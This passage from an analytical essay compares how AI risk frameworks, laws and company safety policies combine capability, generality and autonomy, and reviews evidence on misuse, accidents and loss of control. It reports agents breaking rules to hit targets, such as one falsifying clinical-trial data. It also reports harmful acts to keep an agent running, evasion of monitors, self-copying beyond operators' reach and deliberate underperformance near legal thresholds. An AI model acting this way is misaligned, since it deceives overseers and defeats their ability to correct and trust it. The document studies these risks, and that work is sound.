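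These explanations lead to different judgements of a specialist hacking agent that understands its operators could shut it down. Its generality is low, so a minimum rule based on Aguirre's axes would rate it as fairly safe. Yet it could meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions, and it might know how to copy itself somewhere its operators can't reach. For loss of control, Carlsmith's conditions seem closer to what produces the danger. They are also harder to test, because a model can understand power well without using that understanding to plan.

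Carlsmith means the three conditions to be roughly necessary for the danger, not sufficient, and doubts that any threshold of capability is both. The first of Carlsmith's six premises is that by 2070 it will be possible to build systems that meet these conditions. The other five are that people will have strong incentives to build them, that safe ones will be much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive, that some of these systems will seek power in highly damaging ways, that this will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and that the result will be an existential catastrophe.

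Each premise's probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the probability that all of them are true. Carlsmith's personal estimates were about 65% for the first premise and about 5% for the whole argument, which implies about 8% for the other five together if the first is true. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

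### A tier set by the highest score

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) takes the opposite approach and judges a system by its most worrying axis. It proposes tiers of access. Anyone could download a Tier 1 system, which is for learning. Tier 2 systems, for research and development, can require users to register. Only vetted organisations could use Tier 3 systems, and their use would be recorded.

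Assessors would translate each of four ratings into a tier: capability $C$, autonomy $A$, the consequences of the field in which the system works $D$, and a combined rating for its declared use and demonstrated safety $S$. The system's tier is then the highest of the four:

$$T=\max\{T_C(C),\,T_A(A),\,T_D(D),\,T_S(S)\}.$$

Autonomy has five levels, from 0 to 4. Level 0 systems only answer prompts, level 3 systems act for long periods with authority over external actions, and level 4 systems can acquire resources, create further agents or change their own deployment. Autonomy at level 3 or 4 is a reason to place a system in Tier 3, even if its capability alone would put it in Tier 2.

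Taking the highest score works well for the pathogen program. Toh and Jain count biological design as a high-consequence field, so the program can reach Tier 3 even though it lacks autonomy and generality. But this rule also produces false alarms. Toh and Jain place any system offered for autonomous operation in Tier 3, so an agent that only watered a greenhouse overnight would face the same restrictions as a frontier model.

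Taking the maximum also ignores how ratings combine. Toh and Jain justify the autonomy rating by saying that autonomy multiplies the consequences of a misuse or malfunction, but their formula uses only the highest rating. A system that reaches Tier 2 on all four ratings is therefore placed in the same tier as one that reaches Tier 2 on a single rating and scores lower on the rest. If moderate autonomy makes moderate capability more dangerous, the result won't reflect that.

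### Three systems under six rules

Suppose three systems are scored from 0 to 1. System X is a brilliant general chatbot that can't take actions. System Y is an ordinary office agent that is fairly good at everything. System Z is an expert trading program that runs by itself.

| System | Capability | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

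Whether Y is the most or the least dangerous of the three depends entirely on the rule.

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Most dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | X and Z |
| Product | 0.081 | 0.216 | 0.081 | Y |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Y |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | X and Z |
| Number of scores of at least 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Y |
| Number of scores of at least 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | X and Z |

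A sum lets a high score make up for a low one. With a product or a minimum, any low score pulls the result down sharply, so balanced systems like Y rank higher. The last two rows use Aguirre's method of counting strong axes. If the threshold for "strong" is 0.5, Y belongs in the top tier, but if it is 0.8, Y belongs in the bottom tier and needs no oversight. People who agree on the axes, the scores and the counting method can therefore still disagree completely about how dangerous Y is.

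### Scores that give only an order

Most of the scales in these frameworks are ordinal, although the example so far has treated their scores as real quantities. Like the user-role levels of autonomy, they give an order but not equal steps. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of goal complexity, for instance, an agent that moves from level 1 to level 2 can follow a longer series of actions, while one that moves from level 4 to level 5 can generate its own goals, which may matter more than all the earlier steps combined.

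If the autonomy scores only rank the systems, we can relabel 0.6 as 0.9 and 0.9 as 0.95 without losing any information, because X still has the least autonomy and Z the most. But Y's sum rises from 1.8 to 2.1, while Z's rises only to 1.95 and X's stays at 1.9. Y moves from last place to first, although the systems haven't changed.

Products have the same weakness. With the original scores, Y has the highest product, 0.216. If we relabel a generality of 0.1 as 0.5, Z is still the least general system, but its product rises from 0.081 to 0.405, nearly twice Y's.

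A minimum is safer as long as we relabel every axis in the same way, but it can fail too if we change one axis by itself. Relabelling autonomy scores of 0.1 and 0.6 as 0.01 and 0.05 preserves their order, but the minimum falls to 0.01 for X and 0.05 for Y, so Z comes first with 0.1. To use a minimum or a maximum, we have to know that a given level on one axis is as serious as the same level on another. Toh and Jain's formula has the advantage of making this judgement explicit, because assessors must decide which level of autonomy is as worrying as frontier-level capability before they take the maximum.

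Yes-or-no conditions avoid the problem, because "level 3 or above" covers the same systems whatever numbers we attach to the levels. This is a good reason to prefer thresholds like Carlsmith's or Aguirre's to arithmetic on levels. Their drawback is that they treat a system just below a threshold the same as one far below it.

Engineers have made this mistake for years in failure mode and effects analysis, a common method for finding weak points in a product. They rate each possible failure for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the ratings into a "risk priority number". *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) objects that multiplication isn't defined for such ratings, and that the severity scale mixes several kinds of effect, from annoyances to safety failures. Suppose a safety failure scores 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 2 for difficulty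 of detection, while an annoyance scores 2, 5 and 5. The safety failure gets 40 and the annoyance 50, so the engineers would fix the annoyance first.

Multiplication worked for the invoice agent's thefts because the factors were actual rates and probabilities, but an autonomy score of 0.6 is not a probability.

### Matching the rule to the harm

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rejects multiplying capability, autonomy and access as a universal rule, because that would hide differences between the ways harm can arise. For example, misuse can be severe even if the system has little autonomy. This seems to me to explain the disagreement over Y, since the rules suit different harms.

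A rule that requires several properties at once makes the most sense for a lasting loss of control, because the system would have to understand its situation, plan and act without help. But a low score on one of these should count as evidence of safety only if it would be hard to raise. Aguirre allows for this by calling a system passive only if it would remain very limited after modest modification. A chatbot that anyone could quickly turn into an agent wouldn't be passive by this definition. Requiring several properties at once suits single unauthorised acts less well, because they demand much less of the system.

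For misuse, the maximum score is a better measure, provided that the scores cover specific dangerous skills. The criminal can supply the planning, persistence and knowledge of other fields, so excellent skill in pathogen design is enough to make a system dangerous. Averaging that score with poor ones for law and poetry would hide the danger. Autonomy still matters somewhat, because it lets one criminal run many frauds at once or attempt something beyond their own expertise.

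Accidents fit none of the six rules. The expected loss from an agent's mistakes is roughly

$$\text{number of actions}\times\text{error rate}\times\text{average cost of an error}.$$

Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes 1,000 payments and gets 2% of them wrong, losing $500 each time, for a total of $10,000. A more capable model that gets only 1% wrong would halve the loss to $5,000. If the owner then trusts the agent with larger bills, so that the average mistake costs $1,500, the loss rises to $15,000. All six rules leave out the first effect, because they assume that greater capability never makes a system safer. Toh and Jain's model similarly requires that the permitted breadth of access never increase with capability.

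A regulator could apply a separate rule to each harm and publish all the results. To merge them into one number, the regulator would also have to decide how many accidents are as bad as a small chance of a pandemic, and no measurement of AI systems can settle that.

### Why nobody has fitted the rules to data

None of these frameworks bases its rule on records of harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that choosing and validating a measure for each axis remains a significant task. Toh and Jain write expected risk as a function $R(C,A,D,K)$, where $K$ is the strength of the controls on access, but they don't specify the function. They describe the curves in their diagram of access and capability as illustrative, not measured. Huang and colleagues came closest to a test when they compared the product of three scores with simulated behaviour, but generality wasn't one of the three, so we can't use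 their result to decide how to combine generality with autonomy.

Risk matrices, a more familiar method, are tables that organisations use to turn ratings of frequency and severity into priorities. When Cox (2008) examined them in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, they were popular in fields from counterterrorism to highway construction, but little rigorous research had checked whether they improved decisions.

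Fitting a rule would require scores on every axis for many systems and a record of the harm each one caused. Four profiles like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's would be too few, because a weighted sum with four weights could exactly match any harm record for those four systems. A perfect fit would therefore be no evidence for the rule.

The sample would also need many unbalanced systems like X and Z. If capability, generality and autonomy always rose together, every sensible rule would rank the systems in the same order, so the data couldn't show which was right. The most useful cases would be weak systems that people leave to run alone and very capable ones they supervise closely.

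## The axes that laws and company safety policies use

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to set thresholds without data showing which scores predict harm. European law and American state laws start from the amount of computation used to train a model. Company policies mostly set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

### Training compute in the law

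The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold.

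Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, estimate training compute with a common rule of thumb:

$$C\approx 6ND .$$

$N$ is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and $D$ is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about $9\times10^{24}$ operations, just under the EU threshold. Using 20 trillion tokens raises the total to $1.2\times10^{25}$, which is above the threshold.

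A developer knows both numbers before training starts, so it can warn a regulator before there is a model to test. The calculation also leaves little room for dispute, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what the model can do.

Compute is a stand-in for capability, which is only a stand-in for danger. Burden and colleagues found that ability rose with compute within two families of models, though more slowly at large sizes. Compute is a much less reliable guide to ability when comparing models from different families. The following table gives four models' average ability on ADeLe's scales.

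| Model | Parameters | Average ability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 3.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 7 billion | 3.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 14 billion | 4.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 32 billion | 4.40 |

The 7-billion-parameter model nearly matches Meta's large Llama model, which is 58 times its size. Meta trained the large model on about 15 trillion tokens, which puts its training compute well above the EU threshold. Training the small model would take less than a tenth of the threshold, even with 20 trillion tokens. The small model could do so well because it learned from the outputs of a much stronger model, so its own training compute understates the compute that went into making it.

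Compute also doesn't measure how people will use a model. A compute threshold can't separate Fable from Mythos, for example, because both come from the same training.

### The EU's further criteria

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model to the systemic-risk group even if it falls below the threshold. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, several of which resemble the axes in earlier sections.

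| Criterion in the annex | Closest axis |
|---|---|
| Parameters, training data and training compute | None; these are inputs to capability |
| Types of input and output, such as text and images | Generality |
| Number of tasks it can do without further training | Generality |
| Ability to learn new, distinct tasks | Skill-acquisition efficiency, loosely |
| Level of autonomy | Autonomy |
| Tools it has access to | Opportunity |
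| Number of business users and other registered users | None; this is how many people a fault could reach |

The annex has no weights for the criteria and no rule for combining them. This makes it flexible enough to cover a small model with unusual abilities or an enormous number of users, but a developer can't work out in advance where the threshold is. The annex also lists autonomy as a feature of the model, although autonomy depends heavily on the products others build with the model.

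Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, developers are to consider capabilities, such as long-range planning and automating AI research; propensities, such as deception-related misalignment and resistance to having goals changed; and "affordances", such as tools and human oversight.

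However, the three do not count equally in deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Developers must define levels of risk in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities. This is understandable because propensities are hard to measure. But two equally capable models could then fall in the same level even if one were far more inclined to misbehave.

### Measuring generality against people

Burden and colleagues wrote their study as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and their views are not the Commission's. They address an earlier question in the Act, whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. The legal definition requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks, and they propose a way to test for both.

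They start from 14 mental abilities and keep the four they consider most relevant: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Testers would use ADeLe's demand levels to measure a model's ability in each, then combine the four results.

Ideally, the levels would come from human performance, with about 1 in $10^l$ people able to solve a task at level $l$. At level 3, that means 1 person in 1,000. This becomes impractical at high levels, because testers would need around 100,000 people to expect a single success at level 5. Burden and colleagues suggest extrapolating from easier tasks or recruiting experts. The levels also depend on which people are chosen, as they do in the Levels of AGI matrix.

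For combining the results, they compare several averages. Suppose a model scores 5 in three domains and 1 in the fourth. Its arithmetic mean is 4, but its harmonic mean, which penalises low scores, is

$$\frac{4}{\tfrac15+\tfrac15+\tfrac15+\tfrac11}=2.5 .$$

In a trial of 15 models using ADeLe's existing levels, each model's averages usually differed by less than 0.1 because the models were fairly balanced. The threshold mattered far more. Burden and colleagues think 4.0 matches most people's idea of a general-purpose model, and they give GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o's arithmetic mean was 3.90, so it would narrowly fail, while the 14-billion-parameter model in the table above would pass.

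Companies normally want high scores, but here a low score would spare them legal duties. If the duties applied only to models that passed in at least three of the four domains, a developer whose model barely passed in three could avoid them by making it do slightly worse in one. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that developers could game small differences near a threshold, and recommend controlled testing to stop them from deliberately holding a model back.

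### Company thresholds by type of harm

According to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most such measures are voluntary. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026, has four thresholds. The table compares them with those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

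| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Two thresholds, for known and novel weapons | Two, for known and novel threats | One, which also covers radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Two | One |
| AI research | One, which also covers research in other key fields | Two | Two |
| Manipulation | None | None | One |
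| Autonomy or misalignment | One, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Long-range autonomy studied, but without a threshold | Exploratory levels for reasoning that could undermine human control |

None of the three companies sets a threshold for general ability or breadth. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but Fable's safeguards block some cybersecurity tasks.

Anthropic's two biological thresholds show how specific these definitions can be.

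| | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| What the model provides | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Expertise that otherwise only a few hundred specialists could provide |
| Possible damage | Catastrophic | At least comparable to COVID-19 |
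| Anthropic's response | Filters, vetted access and searches for jailbreaks | Protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |

Both thresholds concern how well a system performs in one field, as the Levels of AGI matrix does for narrow systems, but Anthropic chose the task and the human comparison group with a particular harm in mind. The pathogen-design program from the previous section could cross the higher threshold despite having little generality or autonomy.

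Such thresholds are still hard to apply. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had crossed the first threshold but not the second. Testers can't remove that uncertainty by asking a team to build the weapon, so they have to rely on safer tasks, which may not predict misuse well.

### Where autonomy and misalignment come in

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, treated one form of autonomy as a trigger for stronger safeguards: a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without help. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced that threshold with a checkpoint for further testing, because it no longer thought these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, justified the safeguards. Its early autonomy tests used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours (Anthropic, 2026). Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours is beyond that range.

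Autonomy is only one part of the current threshold for misaligned systems, which applies when people rely heavily on a system, the system has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals by itself and conceal what it is doing. The first two conditions depend on how the system is deployed, so it could cross the threshold without any change to its weights if a company relied on it more or gave it more access.

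A system can cross this threshold without showing any tendency to do harm. That tendency, or propensity, matters afterwards, when the developer has to argue that sabotage is unlikely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. Those arguments correspond roughly to capability, propensity and opportunity. Incidents during cybersecurity tests made Anthropic less certain, and it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

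Google DeepMind's exploratory levels concern whether a model understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. The levels are defined by ability, so a model could reach one without ever trying to escape control.

### A dispute over one threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows that a detailed definition can be hard to apply. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

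Doubling the speed means making two years of normal progress in one. If progress normally multiplies the effective scale of training by $g$ each year, the threshold is an increase by a factor of $g^2$ in a year. In Anthropic's example, a normal ninefold yearly increase would have to become 81-fold.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. That is 1.5% below 2, a gap too small to measure reliably. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models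 had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded in November from METR's findings that the threshold had been met. On November 9, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet it. Zinner reports that a day later Anthropic told investors the company had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic's two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second a forecast for the whole company.

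Outsiders can't easily check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also revised the definition in April and July, and admits that the definition "has proven difficult to operationalize". Such revisions make it harder to hold a company to its earlier definition, though they may well be improvements.

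Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically stop development. Anthropic plans more security research, fuller records of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow them if its competitors don't. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that earlier versions of the policy presented some of these recommendations as commitments that Anthropic would keep whatever its competitors did.

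A company can also act without waiting for a threshold. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its policy allows it to pause even when no rule requires it.

### Singapore's framework for organisations

Most organisations deploy agents built on someone else's model, so they need to assess the agent and its surroundings. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) offers them the Agentic Risk and Capability framework. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

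The framework covers an agent's components (its model, tools, instructions and memory), its design (including access controls and monitoring) and its capabilities. "Capabilities" here are actions the agent can take by itself with the tools and resources available, such as running code or making payments. The term includes much of what earlier sections called opportunity.

An organisation lists possible risks in a register. Each entry must identify the source of the risk, how the failure happens and what harm follows. The failure can come from the agent itself, from outsiders who manipulate it, or from a faulty tool or resource. The wholesaler's invoice agent might have these entries:

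| Source | Failure | Harm | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to make payments | A criminal sends a convincing fake invoice | Fraud | Check new bank details by telephone |
| Payment tool | The tool fails to check who authorised a payment | Unauthorised access | Require a verified login |
| Ability to manage files | The agent overwrites supplier records | Lost data | Keep backups |

This is more useful to the wholesaler than an autonomy level, because each entry points to something the company can fix. It also avoids adding together scores that measure different things. Khoo and colleagues criticise an alternative that tracks authority, autonomy and accountability on separate scales, because organisations would struggle to measure them and set thresholds.

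Their approach requires judgement too. They consider systems with more capabilities inherently riskier, particularly when those capabilities have a large impact. But an agent that can only transfer money may be more dangerous than one that can search the web, transcribe speech and draw pictures. They also suggest keeping only risks supported by research or real cases, which makes the register manageable but could exclude a new kind of failure until it has happened.

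### Simple thresholds and detailed profiles

Burden and colleagues want a legal test that is easy to apply, hard to evade and likely to stay relevant for about two years. Training compute is easy to apply but does less well on the other two criteria. A developer can plan a training run that stops just below the threshold, and better methods can produce the same ability with less computation. To cover the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens, the EU would have to divide its threshold by about 12, which would also bring in many models that pose no special danger.

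Detailed profiles can identify a small model with a dangerous skill, but they give developers more to dispute, including which tasks belong in the test, which people to compare the model with, and which tools it should have. A new model may be in use before those disputes end.

Regulators could use compute to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide which safeguards those models need. The developer of a harmless model above the compute threshold would then have to evaluate it but could still release it. Regulators would still need a way to designate smaller models for testing, as the EU's annex allows, because otherwise nobody would be required to test models below the threshold.

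## Whether any axis predicts harm better than overall capability

Regulators who screen models by training compute assume that overall capability predicts danger well enough. To do better, an axis has to improve predictions of harm among equally capable systems. No study seems to have compared all the axes with capability at once. But researchers have compared how models of different ability misbehave, and some have changed a model's behaviour while barely changing its general ability.

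### The case for overall capability

A system can't carry out an attack beyond its ability, whatever its permissions and inclinations, so capability limits how bad things can get, at least for harms that take skill. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the next five years. They estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths) from AI systems with dangerous capabilities if organisations and governments carry on as they are. That figure reflects their judgement, and it concerns particular abilities such as deception and weapons design rather than overall capability. The experts also gave the same average severity to competition between developers, which isn't a property of any model.

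Capability also predicts many other scores. For instance, Epoch AI's index accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons. *Safetywashing* ranked 26 chat models by a composite of 12 ability tests and compared that ranking with their safety test results.

| What the test measured | Rank correlation with capability | More capable models were |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge useful for biological weapons | 0.88 | More dangerous |
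| Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | 0.86 | More dangerous |
| Knowledge useful for chemical weapons | 0.81 | More dangerous |
| Repeating the user's opinion back | 0.67 | Worse |
| Giving in to jailbreaks | 0.28–0.43 | Somewhat worse |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | Better |

Those models are long out of date, and they ranged from tiny to very large, which tends to raise correlations. Still, overall capability alone was a good guide to their hazardous knowledge. It can't simply be used as a measure of danger, though, because the table also shows that more capable models had more knowledge of weapons but repeated fewer falsehoods.

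The other advantage of capability is that it stays in the weights, whether a company moves the model to a new product or a thief copies it. By contrast, Anthropic changed how often Claude Code asks for approval by changing a default, and a few lines of instructions can greatly change a model's propensities. Better software can help people get more out of a model, so a capability score from before release is closer to a minimum than a fixed value. A developer can't give even a minimum for permissions, because the next customer may set them differently.

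These are good reasons to measure capability first, but knowing how much harm a system could do isn't enough to predict how much it will do. Similarly, a car's top speed limits how bad a crash can be but is little help in predicting which drivers will crash.

### Misuse

For misuse, skill in the dangerous field itself is the closest rival to overall capability as a predictor of harm. The two usually rise together, but a developer can try to reduce that skill alone. TNW's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the share it failed. If the model's other abilities stayed about the same, a general score would not show that difference.

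However, the previous Kimi model scored only 33%. Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57.5 points, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Most of the gain in hacking remained, perhaps because finding flaws in programs takes many of the same skills as writing programs. Someone who looked only at general progress would have been right that the new model was much better at hacking, but would have somewhat overestimated the improvement.

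An AI system that scores well on a test won't necessarily help a criminal in practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of the time, with the models' safety filters switched off.

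Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with models and 12% without. Leading models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, so anyone judging by either a general score or a biology score would have expected the models to help novices more than they did. When participants had to choose DNA sequences and reagents, the models often gave wrong ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching.

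The trial is less reassuring than its headline result suggests. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis added afterwards that combined the tasks, they estimated that models made success 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested were also much weaker than today's.

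The trial shows that test scores can overstate how much a model helps people in practice. But it compared having a model with not having one, so it doesn't show which score best ranks models by the help they give. Testing that would take several groups, each using a model with a different combination of general ability and biology skill.

Misuse also depends on whether a model agrees to help, and overall capability is a poor guide to that. *Safetywashing* found that capability was only weakly linked to giving in to jailbreaks. AgentHarm, which tests whether a model agrees to harmful tasks, was a better predictor in the comparison of 19 models described at the start. Refusals matter most when the developer controls access, because anyone who has the weights can try to train the model to stop refusing.

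### Accidents

More capable agents make fewer mistakes on a given task, so one might expect fewer accidents. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and measured, among other things, whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If $\hat p_t$ is the agent's success rate on task $t$ and there are $T$ tasks, its consistency is

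$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2 .$$

Suppose two invoice agents each handle 80% of invoices correctly, so they have the same accuracy score. One always gets domestic invoices right and foreign ones wrong, so its consistency is 1, and its owner can send the foreign invoices to a manager. The other fails at random on one invoice in five, for a consistency of $(1.6-1)^2=0.36$. Its owner can't tell which payments to check.

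The reliability measures partly depend on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe them as independent of it. An agent that is right 99% of the time can't score below 0.96 for consistency. The paper also uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between an agent's stated confidence and the result, to judge how well the agent predicts its own failures. In *Safetywashing*, Brier scores had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy across chat models. Rising accuracy should therefore have pulled the reliability scores up, which makes their small improvement more striking. Nobody has yet shown that agents with low reliability scores cause more accidents than equally accurate agents with higher scores.

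Capability may also change what failures look like. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into bias, the part that repeats every time, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}} .$$

A model that always picks the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0, and one whose errors cancel out on average has an incoherence of 1. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was quite noisy.

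Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even as erratic failures become less common. If a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, its error is 0.40 and its incoherence is 50%. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.15 is 75% incoherent, though both its squared bias and its variance are lower.

The results are better evidence for task length than for capability. In every model tested, failures became more incoherent as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. The pattern held even when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts by the same model at the same question, where accuracy was similar. Length here means the length of the model's own work, which isn't quite the same as METR's time horizon. It predicts how incoherent a failure will be, but not how much harm it will do.

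Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. However, their tasks mostly had clear right answers, and they believe the training goals for those tasks were sound. They worry that bias would dominate if developers trained a capable model towards a badly specified goal. Erratic failures are also easier to fix when an agent can repeat its work before acting. An invoice agent, for example, can calculate the amount ten times and take the average before it pays, but averaging doesn't help once the money has gone.

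### Loss of control

The strongest models don't behave alike, although they should if capability drove misconduct. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 simulated jobs in which breaking a rule was the easiest way to hit a target. In one job, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but found only 30. MiniMax-M2.7 called the other patients' results "data entry errors" and overwrote them. Other AI models judged how often each agent deliberately broke the rules. The table gives the rates for four developers' models and their predecessors.

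| Models | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% |
| Grok 4.1 and 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% |

The misconduct rates of the four newer models, all from leading developers, span the study's whole range. Across nine pairs of older and newer models, the rate rose in four and fell in five, though only the rises for GPT and Grok were clearly larger than chance would explain. Misconduct therefore doesn't rise or fall steadily with capability, and a model's developer may be a better predictor of it than how capable the model is.

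Weaker models also seem to fail in a different way. Llama 4 Maverick deliberately broke the rules in 16.2% of runs, less often than GPT-5.5. But the judges also scored every run for severity from 0 to 5, counting 3 or more as deliberate, and Llama averaged 1.68 to GPT-5.5's 0.71. Even if all of Llama's deliberate violations scored 5, its other runs must have averaged at least 1.0. GPT-5.5's other runs can't have averaged more than 0.1. Llama's other runs evidently contained many smaller lapses, while GPT-5.5 usually either behaved almost perfectly or broke the rules on purpose.

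The setting also mattered a great deal. In two of the jobs, agents had to check experimental data against a statistical threshold and report the result. Agents misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal and 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal, although their capability scores would be the same in both. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents may have seen different risks and responsibilities in the two roles.

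*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found misconduct in 22% to 98% of runs across ten models. The agents faced dilemmas in which a harmful act would help a user or keep the agent running. Larger models and models trained to reason didn't misbehave less overall, though the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Qwen took fewer harmful preparatory steps and went straight to the final harmful act in about 80% of runs.

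Those rates are probably much higher than in ordinary work. The agents chose from six actions, three of them harmful, and listing the harmful options may have encouraged the agents to take them, as it did in Kanchi's experiments. Agents also misbehaved more often when the simulation gave only minor warnings about improper actions (98.7% of runs) than when it firmly rejected them (64.1%).

Models of similar skill can differ in how much harm they tend to do. In *VirtualCrime* (2026), a simulation of criminal activity, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out individual turns almost equally well but differed widely in their tendency to do excessive harm. Two models are too few to show a pattern, but the comparison is useful because it holds ability nearly constant.

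Huang and colleagues retrained a single model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the motives where it had scored worst, such as self-preservation and flattery. Its average on five general tests barely moved, from 86.2 to 85.7, but the share of simulations in which it completed a harmful task unnoticed fell from 32% to 25%. When they also told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect from this model, the share fell to 22%. This is some of the best evidence that propensity matters in addition to capability, because capability hardly changed.

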